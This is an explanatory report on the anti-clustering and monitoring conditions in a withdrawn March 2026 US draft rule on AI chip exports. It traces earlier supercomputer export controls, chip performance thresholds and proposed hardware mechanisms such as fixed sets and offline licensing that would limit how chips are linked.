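# Monitoring and Anti-Clustering Conditions in the March 2026 US Draft Rule on AI Chip Exports

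## How chip export licences work and why AI chips are linked together

A March 2026 draft US rule on AI chip exports would have let small foreign buyers avoid needing an export licence if the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, monitored the chips and the recipient agreed to use software that prevented anyone from linking them to other chips in a "cluster", according to a document that Alper and Nellis described for Reuters on 5 March. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026), and never officially published its text.

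AI chips are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Training and running an AI model consist largely of these operations. The monitoring condition reflects export officials' long-standing concern with where sensitive goods go after a sale. The reason for limiting how many chips may work together is less obvious and lies in how developers train large models.

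### Licences and license exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States or to change hands abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but the EAR still cover these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology.

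An exporter first classifies the item. Advanced AI chips mostly fall under entry 3A090 in BIS's control list, and computers containing them under 4A090, so a controlled chip is still controlled when it is installed in a server. The exporter then checks whether the destination, buyer and intended use require a licence. If they do, the exporter applies and BIS decides under a stated policy. When BIS (2023) extended its AI chip controls to more countries, it adopted a presumption of approval for most of the destinations concerned and a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS can change this policy without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter certified, among other things, that the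 chips would undergo independent testing in the United States.

In practice, most US allies were not subject to these licence requirements. A January 2025 rule had extended the requirement for AI chips to the whole world, but BIS never enforced it. The March 2026 draft would have restored a worldwide requirement. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) described it as restricting exports to anywhere in the world without US approval. An exemption for small purchases was therefore important, because without one a German university that wanted fifty chips might have had to wait for a US licensing decision.

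The EAR's usual tool for such exemptions is the license exception. BIS's *Part 740*, the chapter of the EAR on the subject, defines it as an authorization to export "under stated conditions" items that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter does not normally apply for anything. It reads the conditions, decides whether the shipment meets them, enters the exception's code on the export filing where one is required, and keeps records. Using the exception counts as certifying that the shipment meets every condition. The company thus makes the judgement that BIS would have made on a licence application, and BIS checks afterwards, if it checks at all. (There are intermediate cases. In 2023 BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, and it can require an exporter to give notice before using any exception.)

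Reuters referred only to an "exemption". Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) says this would most likely have been a license exception, which seems right given how the EAR work.

A licence exception covers only exports that meet its terms, so an exporter whose shipment fails them has exported without the required licence and made a false certification. BIS can also act without proving a violation. It may suspend or revoke any exception without notice for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and an exporter who loses an exception has to go back to applying for licences. BIS may also stop a shipment at any stage, and may order goods already in transit to be returned or unloaded at any port of call. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* shows the same powers in force in July 2026.

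The recipient also risks liability, because the EAR cover reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. The broadest provision is General Prohibition 10. Fudan University explains that a party that knows, or has reason to know, of a violation involving a controlled item may not take part in any transaction involving that item. This could hurt a data centre more than a fine, since companies that service or host the chips risk liability themselves once they know of a violation. Fudan lists civil penalties, business restrictions and criminal liability among the possible consequences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

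Public accounts of the March 2026 draft leave unclear how it would have divided blame if a buyer had switched off the anti-clustering software a year after delivery. The seller might have lost the exception for that customer or for all customers, or it might have avoided any penalty if it had detected the change through its monitoring and told BIS.

### Diversion and Country Group D:5

Diversion is the movement of exported chips to a buyer, place or use that the export rules do not allow. For example, a company in a country with no licence requirement openly buys servers, then resells them to a customer in China. The paperwork for the original sale may be correct, and the exporter may not learn of the resale for months, if ever. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that took effect in November, named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand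 and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

Much of the law on AI chips depends on Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the list includes China, and that US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules repeatedly refer to "D:5 or Macau". Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* gives Russia, Venezuela and Afghanistan as further examples of embargoed countries. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, BIS takes the members from the State Department's embargo list, which controls if the two differ. Membership can change for reasons unrelated to computing. For example, BIS (2026) amended its rules in February to reflect Cambodia's removal after the United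 States lifted its arms embargo.

The restriction applies to companies as well as territory. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in D:5 or Macau, wherever the chips are going. A Beijing company therefore cannot avoid this requirement by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Dubai. It can still try to buy through a firm that hides who owns it, or rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, which differs from diversion because the chips never move.

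In its 2023 rule, BIS said it controls advanced chips because models trained on them can help in designing and using weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance systems. It also wrote that China was seeking the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

On this view, small sales pose two risks. The chips can be moved to a forbidden destination, and separate lots can be pooled in one place. Twenty purchases of 999 chips, each too small to attract much attention, add up to 19,980 chips. The monitoring condition seems meant to address the first risk and the anti-clustering condition the second, though Commerce never publicly explained either.

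### Measuring a chip's computing power

To decide which chips to control, BIS needs a measure of how powerful a chip is. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation)

Bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. Chips typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a count of operations alone would depend heavily on their bit length. Multiplying the count by the bit length mostly removes the difference.

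For example, the Nvidia H100, which many AI developers used from 2023 onwards, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it performs about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives nearly the same TPP. The EAR use these "dense" rates, which count every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high, which apply only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve a zero.

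The 2023 rule sets one threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. According to Fudan University, the January 2026 case-by-case policy for China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and caps their memory bandwidth. BIS also adds up TPP across many chips. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. It takes 758 H100s to exceed that total.

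However, TPP doesn't account for how chips are connected. A thousand H100s, each in a separate office, have the same total TPP as a thousand in one hall connected by a fast network, but only the second arrangement is of much use for training a large model.

### Why developers link chips into clusters

A cluster is a group of chips connected by fast links so they can work on one computation. In January 2025, BIS issued a worldwide licensing rule, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* summarised as governing access to the most advanced models and the large clusters of chips "necessary to train them". Clusters are necessary for two reasons, both of which can be shown with simple arithmetic.

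One reason to link AI chips is to finish training sooner. If a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, a single H100 working at its peak 8-bit rate would need about 1,600 years. Twenty thousand H100s would need 29 days at that rate, or more realistically two to three months, since chips in real training runs spend much of their time below peak.

The other is memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. A model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a common training method uses about 16 bytes to store each parameter and the working values used to update it. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16,000 gigabytes for these values alone, which is the memory of about 200 H100s.

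Because the work is split up, the chips have to keep exchanging data. In the simplest arrangement, each chip, or small group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's errors on that batch. The chips must average their gradients before updating the model, so that every copy changes in the same way. This happens at every step, and a long run has many thousands of steps. If the network is slow, expensive chips sit idle at each one.

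When the model is too big for one chip, developers also divide the model itself. They can put different layers on different chips, which pass intermediate results from one chip to the next. Or they can split the calculations inside a single layer across several chips, which have to swap partial results several times per layer. The second method needs by far the fastest links, so developers generally use it only among chips that sit close together.

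AI chips are connected at two levels. Inside a server or rack, special-purpose links join the chips so tightly that software can treat them almost as one large processor. Between racks, chips communicate over a data-centre network of switches and optical cables, which is slower but can connect tens of thousands of chips.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 shows both levels. Nvidia designed this rack as a single machine, with 72 GPUs already linked by its NVLink technology. Each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack, but only 100 gigabytes per second (800 gigabits per second) over the network to GPUs in other racks.

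The phrase "linked to other chips" is ambiguous because a single GB300 NVL72 rack already contains 72 linked chips, and a customer who stays under 1,000 chips can own thirteen such racks. A ban on all linking would rule out the rack as sold. A ban only on linking racks to each other would leave each customer with separate 72-chip machines, which are of little use for training the largest models but can still do a lot of other work. For instance, answering users' questions with a finished model rarely needs more than one rack at a time, because one user's request does not depend on another's and there are no gradients to average.

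### Promises, software and hardware

The strength of a limit on linking also depends on how it is enforced. If the limit is only a legal promise, the buyer can still link the chips, and only the prospect of a penalty discourages it. Software can block the connection in ordinary use, but someone with full control of the computer may be able to remove or replace that software. A hardware-enabled mechanism puts the check into the chip or its firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip), where it is much harder for the owner to reach. Researchers have proposed "fixed sets", which would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a predetermined group of chips, and "offline licensing", under which a chip would run only while it held a valid, renewable digital licence. The March 2026 draft, as Alper and Nellis described it, included a promise to use software to limit linking.

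## 1990s to January 2025: earlier US attempts to limit linked computers

In the 1990s, the Commerce Department let American companies sell supercomputers to countries such as China, India and Russia if the buyer accepted close supervision, including limits on connecting the machine to others. This system suited large, rare machines, but it worked much less well once engineers could build a comparable computer from ordinary ones.

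### Safeguard plans for supercomputers

At the time, the government measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. (The bureau became BIS in 2002.) Western Europe, Japan and a few other allies made up Tier 1, where exporters needed no licence for any computer. Exporters to Tier 3, which included China, India, Russia and Israel, needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, or above 2,000 if the buyer was military or worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, faced something close to a ban.

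A licence could come with a safeguard plan. After several agencies reviewed the application, the bureau chose conditions from a published list of more than thirty and told the exporter which ones applied. The buyer signed the plan, accepting the conditions, and the export control authorities of the buyer's country certified it.

Many of the conditions on the list required the exporter to monitor how the buyer used the computer. The exporter could have to station staff at the computer centre, or keep them readily available, and send monthly usage reports jointly with the buyer's security personnel. An independent consultant, paid by the buyer, would audit the usage every quarter. The exporter also had to pass on any information about possible violations. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that a monthly report would take thirty minutes to prepare, which seems too low.

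The list also required the computer to run software that kept out unauthorised users, limited usage and logged every job. A buyer with full control of the machine could have removed this software, but two other conditions addressed this. Only the exporter's representatives could see or change the operating system's source code, and the exporter did all the maintenance. The software condition therefore depended on the exporter's staff having continued access to the machine.

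By 2001, the list in *Part 742* of the Export Administration Regulations had 36 conditions. One could require the exporting company to keep a remote electronic connection to the computer and use it to inspect work in progress and audit all work performed. This is quite close to the 2026 monitoring condition, except that the earlier condition covered one machine in one known building. Banks, insurers and some other commercial users usually got a shorter list.

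The 1996 list barred buyers from networking the computer to others outside the computer centre without permission. This was probably meant to keep unapproved people off the machine, since the condition allowed connections inside the centre. Another provision in the same rule, closer to the later concern, barred exporters from using a general licence (the predecessor of today's license exception) for items they knew the buyer would use to raise a computer's performance above the licence's limit.

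BIS later made this an explicit promise by the buyer. The standard plan in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, written after a rule change in April 2006, required prior authorisation for any "aggregation or upgrade" that would increase the computer's rated performance. Of all the older provisions, this one most resembles the anti-clustering condition. But it relied on a signature, two years of usage logs and the threat of an inspection, and did not require software that would prevent the connection. The EAR still contained a safeguard-plan requirement in August 2026.

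In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress then added its own checks in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Section 1213 also required Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification of every such computer. An official who visited the site could confirm that the machine was there, but establishing whether the buyer had used it for weather forecasts or warhead design was much harder and depended on logs.

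### Clusters of ordinary computers

These controls assumed that a powerful computer was a single object that someone had sold. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now the Government Accountability Office, concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that the system was ineffective for this reason. Exporters needed a licence to sell countries like China and Russia a computer above 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS by linking readily available machines that needed no licence. The report included photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and the other at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

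Linking computers was also cheap, adding 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, according to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis that GAO cited. The resulting cluster performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, and the software was widely available. The laboratory wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". The Congressional Research Service counted a cluster of workstations or personal computers as a high performance computer in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

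Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO, however, that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without vendor software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Livermore thought this would trouble India and China less, since they had plenty of cheap skilled labour. Some military problems also couldn't be split among separate machines, so controls on the most powerful single computers might still have had some effect. Training an AI model can be split up well, which makes it harder to restrict with such controls.

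GAO also objected to how the government measured performance. It wrote that one cannot multiply a single machine's MTOPS by the number of machines, because this ignores the time they take to share out tasks and exchange results. The same objection applies to the TPP totals that BIS uses today.

GAO collected twelve ideas for repairing the system but did not judge whether they were feasible. Two resemble the 2026 conditions. One was to attach a monitoring device to each exported computer that would report to the United States. Government and industry experts pointed out that this needed the buyer's cooperation, that privacy concerns might drive away legitimate customers, and that an unsupervised buyer could tamper with the device undetected. They added that even a working monitor would not show what the computer was being used for.

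The other idea was to control the switches, interface cards and similar equipment that connect computers. The experts considered this extremely difficult, if not impossible, because companies all over the world made such equipment and sold it cheaply. Such controls would work only if the technology came solely from the United States or from countries bound to enforce the same controls. Industry representatives said the exception was some high-end equipment that was proprietary and needed the vendor's support. That exception matters more now than it did in 2000 because NVLink is Nvidia's own technology, although many companies sell the slower networks used between racks.

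GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to study the options. Commerce and the Defense Department said they were already looking into the matter, but provided no documents showing this when GAO asked. Meanwhile the government kept raising the threshold. The January 2002 increase took it from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The new level was almost seven times that of August 2000. In practice the government stopped trying to control computers that others could match with a cluster.

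### The 2022 interconnect threshold

Controls on linking returned in October 2022, this time applied to individual chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS now calls TPP and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting traffic in both directions but not connections to memory. The new control therefore did not cover chips that were fast at arithmetic but exchanged data below that rate.

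Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip with the same arithmetic performance and a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said customers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the US limit. In 2023 it also reduced the link speed of the newer H100 to produce the H800.

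| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s, both directions) | Performance density | Controlled under October 2022 rule | Controlled under October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The slower links delayed only transfers between chips inside the same server. Half of the rated speed is available in each direction, so sending 60 gigabytes to a neighbouring chip takes 0.2 seconds on an A100 and 0.3 seconds on an A800. The difference is larger for the newer chips, at 0.13 seconds on an H100 and 0.3 seconds on an H800. The H800 could use the same network between servers as the H100, and the rule did not limit how many chips a buyer could connect.

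Engineers can also arrange the work so that less data crosses the slow links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in a little under two months, according to its December 2024 technical report. The company avoided splitting the calculations inside a single layer across several chips, the method that depends most on fast links. Working around the restriction presumably took extra effort or money, but it did not stop DeepSeek from building a cluster and training a leading model on it.

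The October 2023 rule removed the link-speed test. BIS didn't directly explain why, and its reply to a commenter who had asked how to calculate the transfer rate is confusing. BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter", yet the new thresholds contain no such test. It probably removed the test because, as it wrote elsewhere in the rule, it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS named no products, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

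BIS replaced link speed with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres (counting only the parts made with advanced transistors). The strictest control now covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A lighter category covers certain chips with less computing power or lower density.

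BIS created the density test to stop buyers from getting round the TPP threshold by linking many smaller chips into an equally powerful cluster. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so all four would still be controlled. Nvidia would have to cut it into ten pieces, with a TPP of 1,583 each, to get below 1,600. Customers would then need ten times as many chips and far more links between them, which would make the cluster slower and more expensive.

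This is the problem GAO raised in 2000, and BIS solved only part of it. BIS could not stop buyers from linking weak chips, so it extended the control to chips that would be worth linking. The test applies only at the point of sale, so buyers of uncontrolled chips may then connect as many as they can afford.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one branch of the lighter category begins, and its density is too low for the other branch. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the chip the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. In April 2025, eighteen months after dropping link speed from the controls, the government brought it back through an instruction to Nvidia alone. The company now needed a licence to sell China the H20 and, according to its regulatory filing, any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect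 bandwidth or a combination of the two. The filing says the government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

### The 2023 request for a limit on linking

The October 2023 rule also contained a list of questions for the public, the second of which is the clearest forerunner of the anti-clustering condition. BIS asked for "proposed technical solutions" that would keep controlled chips and computers from being used "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and a "dual-use" model has both civilian and military applications. BIS said that products with such a limit "could then be exempted" from the chip controls.

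In one possible design BIS described, a manufacturer would sell a set of components, including up to perhaps 256 AI chips, that could communicate with one another at full speed. The set as a whole could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside it, in at least one direction. To enforce this, each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in a tamperproof part of the chip. A chip from another set would lack the right signature and could not join.

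A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would severely slow training across several of these sets. Suppose each set held a copy of a trillion-parameter model, and the sets averaged their gradients after every step. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients would come to 2,000 gigabytes and take 33 minutes to leave each set. Over a run of 50,000 steps, these transfers alone would take more than three years. With an ordinary data-centre network, 256 H100s could send the same data in about a sixth of a second. A single set could still train small and medium-sized models, which BIS wanted to allow, but 256 H100s would need more than six years at peak speed for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

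A limit on data in one direction would be enough to block training across several sets, because each set must both send and receive. Limiting only outgoing data would leave the owner free to load large datasets, and it would hardly affect a service that answers users in text, because text takes up very little space.

BIS asked for designs that "would be difficult to circumvent" and for estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand. It also invited other proposals for hardware-based exemptions. The bargain was roughly the same as in the March 2026 draft, but the limit was much stricter, and the chip itself, rather than the recipient's software, would have enforced it.

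In its January 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the main trade body for American chipmakers, gave the question one paragraph, which it called "a cautionary note". It argued that the damage would go well beyond the cost of designing the mechanism, because foreign customers would worry about privacy and the US government's ability to monitor how they used their chips, and would buy elsewhere. It also thought it highly unlikely that such mechanisms could track semiconductors, "of which over one trillion are shipped each year".

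The second argument is weak because nearly all of those trillion semiconductors are cheap parts for cars, phones and household appliances, while the question concerned only AI chips above the control thresholds. BIS's example also did not involve tracking, since a chip can block connections to unrecognized devices without reporting anything to anyone.

The first argument is better, because it depends on what customers believe. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta can't easily verify that a locked-down component made to satisfy the US government does nothing except restrict bandwidth. Experts told GAO much the same thing about monitoring devices in 2000. The Semiconductor Industry Association said elsewhere in its comments that foreign customers were already avoiding American components because they feared delays and future restrictions, including customers the rules did not directly affect. More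 than 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales were overseas, so the association's members had a lot to lose. They also had an interest in making that case, and the comments don't estimate how many sales they would lose under a limit on linking.

The association had a related complaint about the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which required exporters shipping to China to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The association called this "effectively a new license requirement". The complaint applies to any exemption with heavy conditions, because a seller gains little from avoiding a licence if meeting the conditions takes as much work as applying for one.

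Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, responded with a chip design of the kind BIS had in mind. BIS did not adopt an exemption based on such a design, and its next worldwide rule took a simpler approach to small buyers.

### The January 2025 exception for small orders

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Its worldwide license requirement would have applied to every university and hospital that wanted a few servers, so BIS included a license exception called Low Processing Performance. The name is misleading because the exception covered even BIS's most tightly controlled chips, as long as their combined processing performance was low.

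Each recipient could obtain up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year under the exception. For the H100, the division is:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699

A recipient could therefore have bought 1,699 H100s a year, usually rounded to 1,700, without a licence. Because the limit was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips if they were more powerful. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allowance would have covered 747 of them. Recipients located or headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau could not use the exception.

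The recipient had to give the exporter a certification before the first shipment. The limit applied to the recipient's purchases from all suppliers together, and one seller could not see what another had sold, so the recipient had to add up the total and vouch for it.

The exception did not restrict how recipients linked their chips. A recipient could have put all 1,699 H100s in one room and connected them with the fastest network available. That cluster would have needed 344 days at peak speed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, or two to three years at realistic speeds. A run a tenth of that size would have taken two to three months at realistic speeds. The allowance also reset each January, so a buyer could have acquired more than 5,000 H100s over three years and linked them all in one cluster.

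Several buyers could have gone further by pooling their chips. Twelve recipients, each within its limit, could have acquired a total of 20,388 H100s in a single year, about as many as in the cluster that could finish the larger run in a few months. The EAR's transfer rules would have limited their ability to resell the chips to one owner. But the quantity limit would not have stopped the twelve from keeping ownership, placing their servers in the same data centre and renting them all to one customer.

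The limit was easy to apply. An exporter could check its own sales with a spreadsheet, and the limit required no special features in the chip or its software. It let BIS cap how much computing power one small buyer could add in a year, while leaving the buyer free to use that power in whatever way was most efficient. The March 2026 draft would have added a restriction on that use.

Exporters never had to rely on the exception. They were due to begin complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department formally rescinded it later.

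## 2024 to 2025: chip designs that would enforce a limit on linking

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper whose subtitle begins "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items Otherwise Classified". That wording is almost unchanged from the question about linking that BIS had asked the public three months earlier. Kulp and colleagues described two mechanisms, the fixed set and offline licensing.

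### Fixed sets

BIS's own example, a group of up to 256 chips with a slow connection to everything outside it, was effectively a fixed set, in which the manufacturer decides before the sale which chips belong together. Each chip in a set of 256 gets a secret key for signing messages and a list of the identities of the other 255. Whenever two chips connect, they first exchange signed identities. The link runs at full speed only if each chip finds the other on its list; otherwise the chips slow it down or drop it. A university that bought 256 chips this year and another 256 next year would have two groups that could exchange data only slowly.

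This version, with a list and an opening exchange, appears in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a primer by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They call the mechanism "bandwidth bottlenecking" and say the devices could instead count the chips on their high-speed network and slow down or shut off when the count passed a set number.

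Counting chips makes repairs easier than listing them, because a technician can swap any chip for any other. With a list, the other 255 chips would reject a replacement until someone with authority updated them. Replacements would often be needed. Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a set of 256 would have a fault about every three weeks, though not every fault requires a new chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists secure replacement among the open questions. The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

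They also describe a looser design, the "adjustable cap". Each chip has a limit on how many others it may communicate with, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can change that limit. If the regulator lowers it, the chips cut connections the next time they check. This would suit a buyer who becomes more or less trusted over time. It also creates a new way to attack the chips, by sending them a forged instruction to raise the cap.

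All these designs fail if the owner can read or change certain parts of the chip. An owner who copies a chip's secret key can make an outside chip pass as a member of the group, and one who can edit the list, the cap or the firmware that checks them can switch the limit off. O'Gara and colleagues would therefore use a hardware root of trust, a small protected component that the owner cannot alter and that confirms the rest of the chip is running approved firmware. A chip that detected altered firmware or an unexpected extra connection would disable itself.

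It is less clear where in a data centre the check should happen. Operators already use management software that can show how a cluster is connected, and O'Gara and colleagues think this may be the easiest solution when the owner is cooperative. But they doubt that a government could require such software without leaving easy ways round it. Data centres also differ in layout and mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own tools. These points count against the March 2026 draft, which reportedly relied on the recipient's software.

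Moving the check into the chips or switches creates a different problem, because each device, whether a network switch or a server's main processor, can detect only its own direct connections and not the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that a chip sends to other chips. A chip without the right key could not read the data, so whoever handed out the keys would decide how many chips could work together, and no single device would need information about the full layout.

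The H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the server's main processor, but it would probably need more of them to encrypt NVLink. Nvidia has since advertised encrypted NVLink connections for its next generation of chips, Blackwell. AI companies want this feature anyway because it makes stealing a model harder for an intruder while the chips are working on it.

Chipmakers might also find the limit itself useful. Nvidia sells gaming GPUs for much less than its data-centre chips, and some customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and linked them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Kulp and colleagues also aimed to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer", as quoted in the survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The survey lists restricting cluster configurations as an open problem.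 Engineers might be able to do it with existing security modules, or they might need new protocols and hardware.

### How slow the outside link has to be

A fixed set is only as strict as the speed it allows between groups. Take a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to 140 gigabytes. To average them after each step, the groups usually pass partial sums around first and then the finished averages. With N groups, each one sends

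2 × (N − 1)/N × 140 GB

which approaches 280 gigabytes as the number of groups grows. (With only two groups it is 140.) Sending 280 gigabytes takes 5.6 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, which is the speed of one H100's ordinary network port. Over a link of 1 gigabyte per second, the outside limit in BIS's 2023 example, it takes 280 seconds.

Whether that is a long time depends on how long the calculation takes. Suppose there are sixteen groups of 256 H100s, and each group processes a million tokens (fragments of words) per step. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, each step's calculation takes about four seconds. If the chips wait for each exchange to finish, the totals over 50,000 steps are roughly as follows.

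| Arrangement | Calculation per step | Exchange per step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 groups, 50 GB/s between groups | 4 s | 5.6 s | under 6 days |
| 16 groups, 1 GB/s between groups | 4 s | 280 s | over 5 months |
| 1 group doing all the work alone | 66 s | none | about 38 days |

If the links between groups are limited to 1 gigabyte per second, training on sixteen groups is slower than training on one. At 50 gigabytes per second, training on sixteen groups is about seven times as fast as on one. A limit that seems severe compared with NVLink's hundreds of gigabytes per second could therefore have very little effect.

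A larger model doesn't change this comparison much, because the calculation and the gradients both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The comparison does change with the size of the groups, the number of tokens per step and how often the developer chooses to exchange gradients. Some legitimate work, such as weather simulation, also needs fast links between many processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility review from April 2026, found no quantitative analysis in the literature of which limit would stop the largest training runs while permitting ordinary high-performance computing. BIS had not explained its figure of 1 gigabyte per second.

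*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will bring modest benefits at first and become less effective, perhaps quickly, as developers learn to train with less communication. It recommends using them only alongside something that tracks or limits total computation. A fixed set does not limit that total, since the owner of one group can keep training for years.

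### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, a small signed file that the chip itself reads. This licence is unrelated to an export licence. The chip also needs a meter to record how much work it has done and a way to slow down or stop when the allowance runs out. Commercial versions exist, such as Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of processors they already own.

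Kulp and colleagues considered metering several quantities, including arithmetic operations, energy, memory traffic and the volume of data crossing links such as NVLink. Metering the data that crosses links would make the licence a limit on linking. They did not expect metering to slow the chips noticeably, because Nvidia's GPUs already track many of these quantities.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest version that a manufacturer could install on existing chips with a firmware update. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular beats that time a chip's operations. Every AI chip can count them, and they track how long the chip has been in use. Because the design is so simple, the licence can only permit all uses of a chip or none, so a licensed chip can join a cluster of any size and an unlicensed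 one cannot do even harmless work.

When the chip starts up, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then checks its memory for a licence, which contains a device number, a licence number and a quantity of clock cycles. The chip accepts the licence if the device number is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the quantity is plausible and the signature matches the regulator's public key in the firmware. It records the licence number, adds the cycles to its allowance and runs normally, counting down. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it requests one and does no calculations until it arrives.

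Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at a little under 2 billion cycles per second, so it would use up the licence in about six days. A smuggler who could not get more licences would then have an unusable chip. The regulator could also inspect a data centre at random and stop issuing licences for any missing chips.

Most of the design consists of answers to ways of cheating:

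| Attack | Petrie's countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Install altered firmware | The chip starts only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed |
| Install old firmware from before the restriction | A counter that can only go up sets the lowest version allowed |
| Use one licence repeatedly | The chip remembers the highest licence number it has used |
| Copy one licence to many chips | Each licence works with a single, unchangeable device number |
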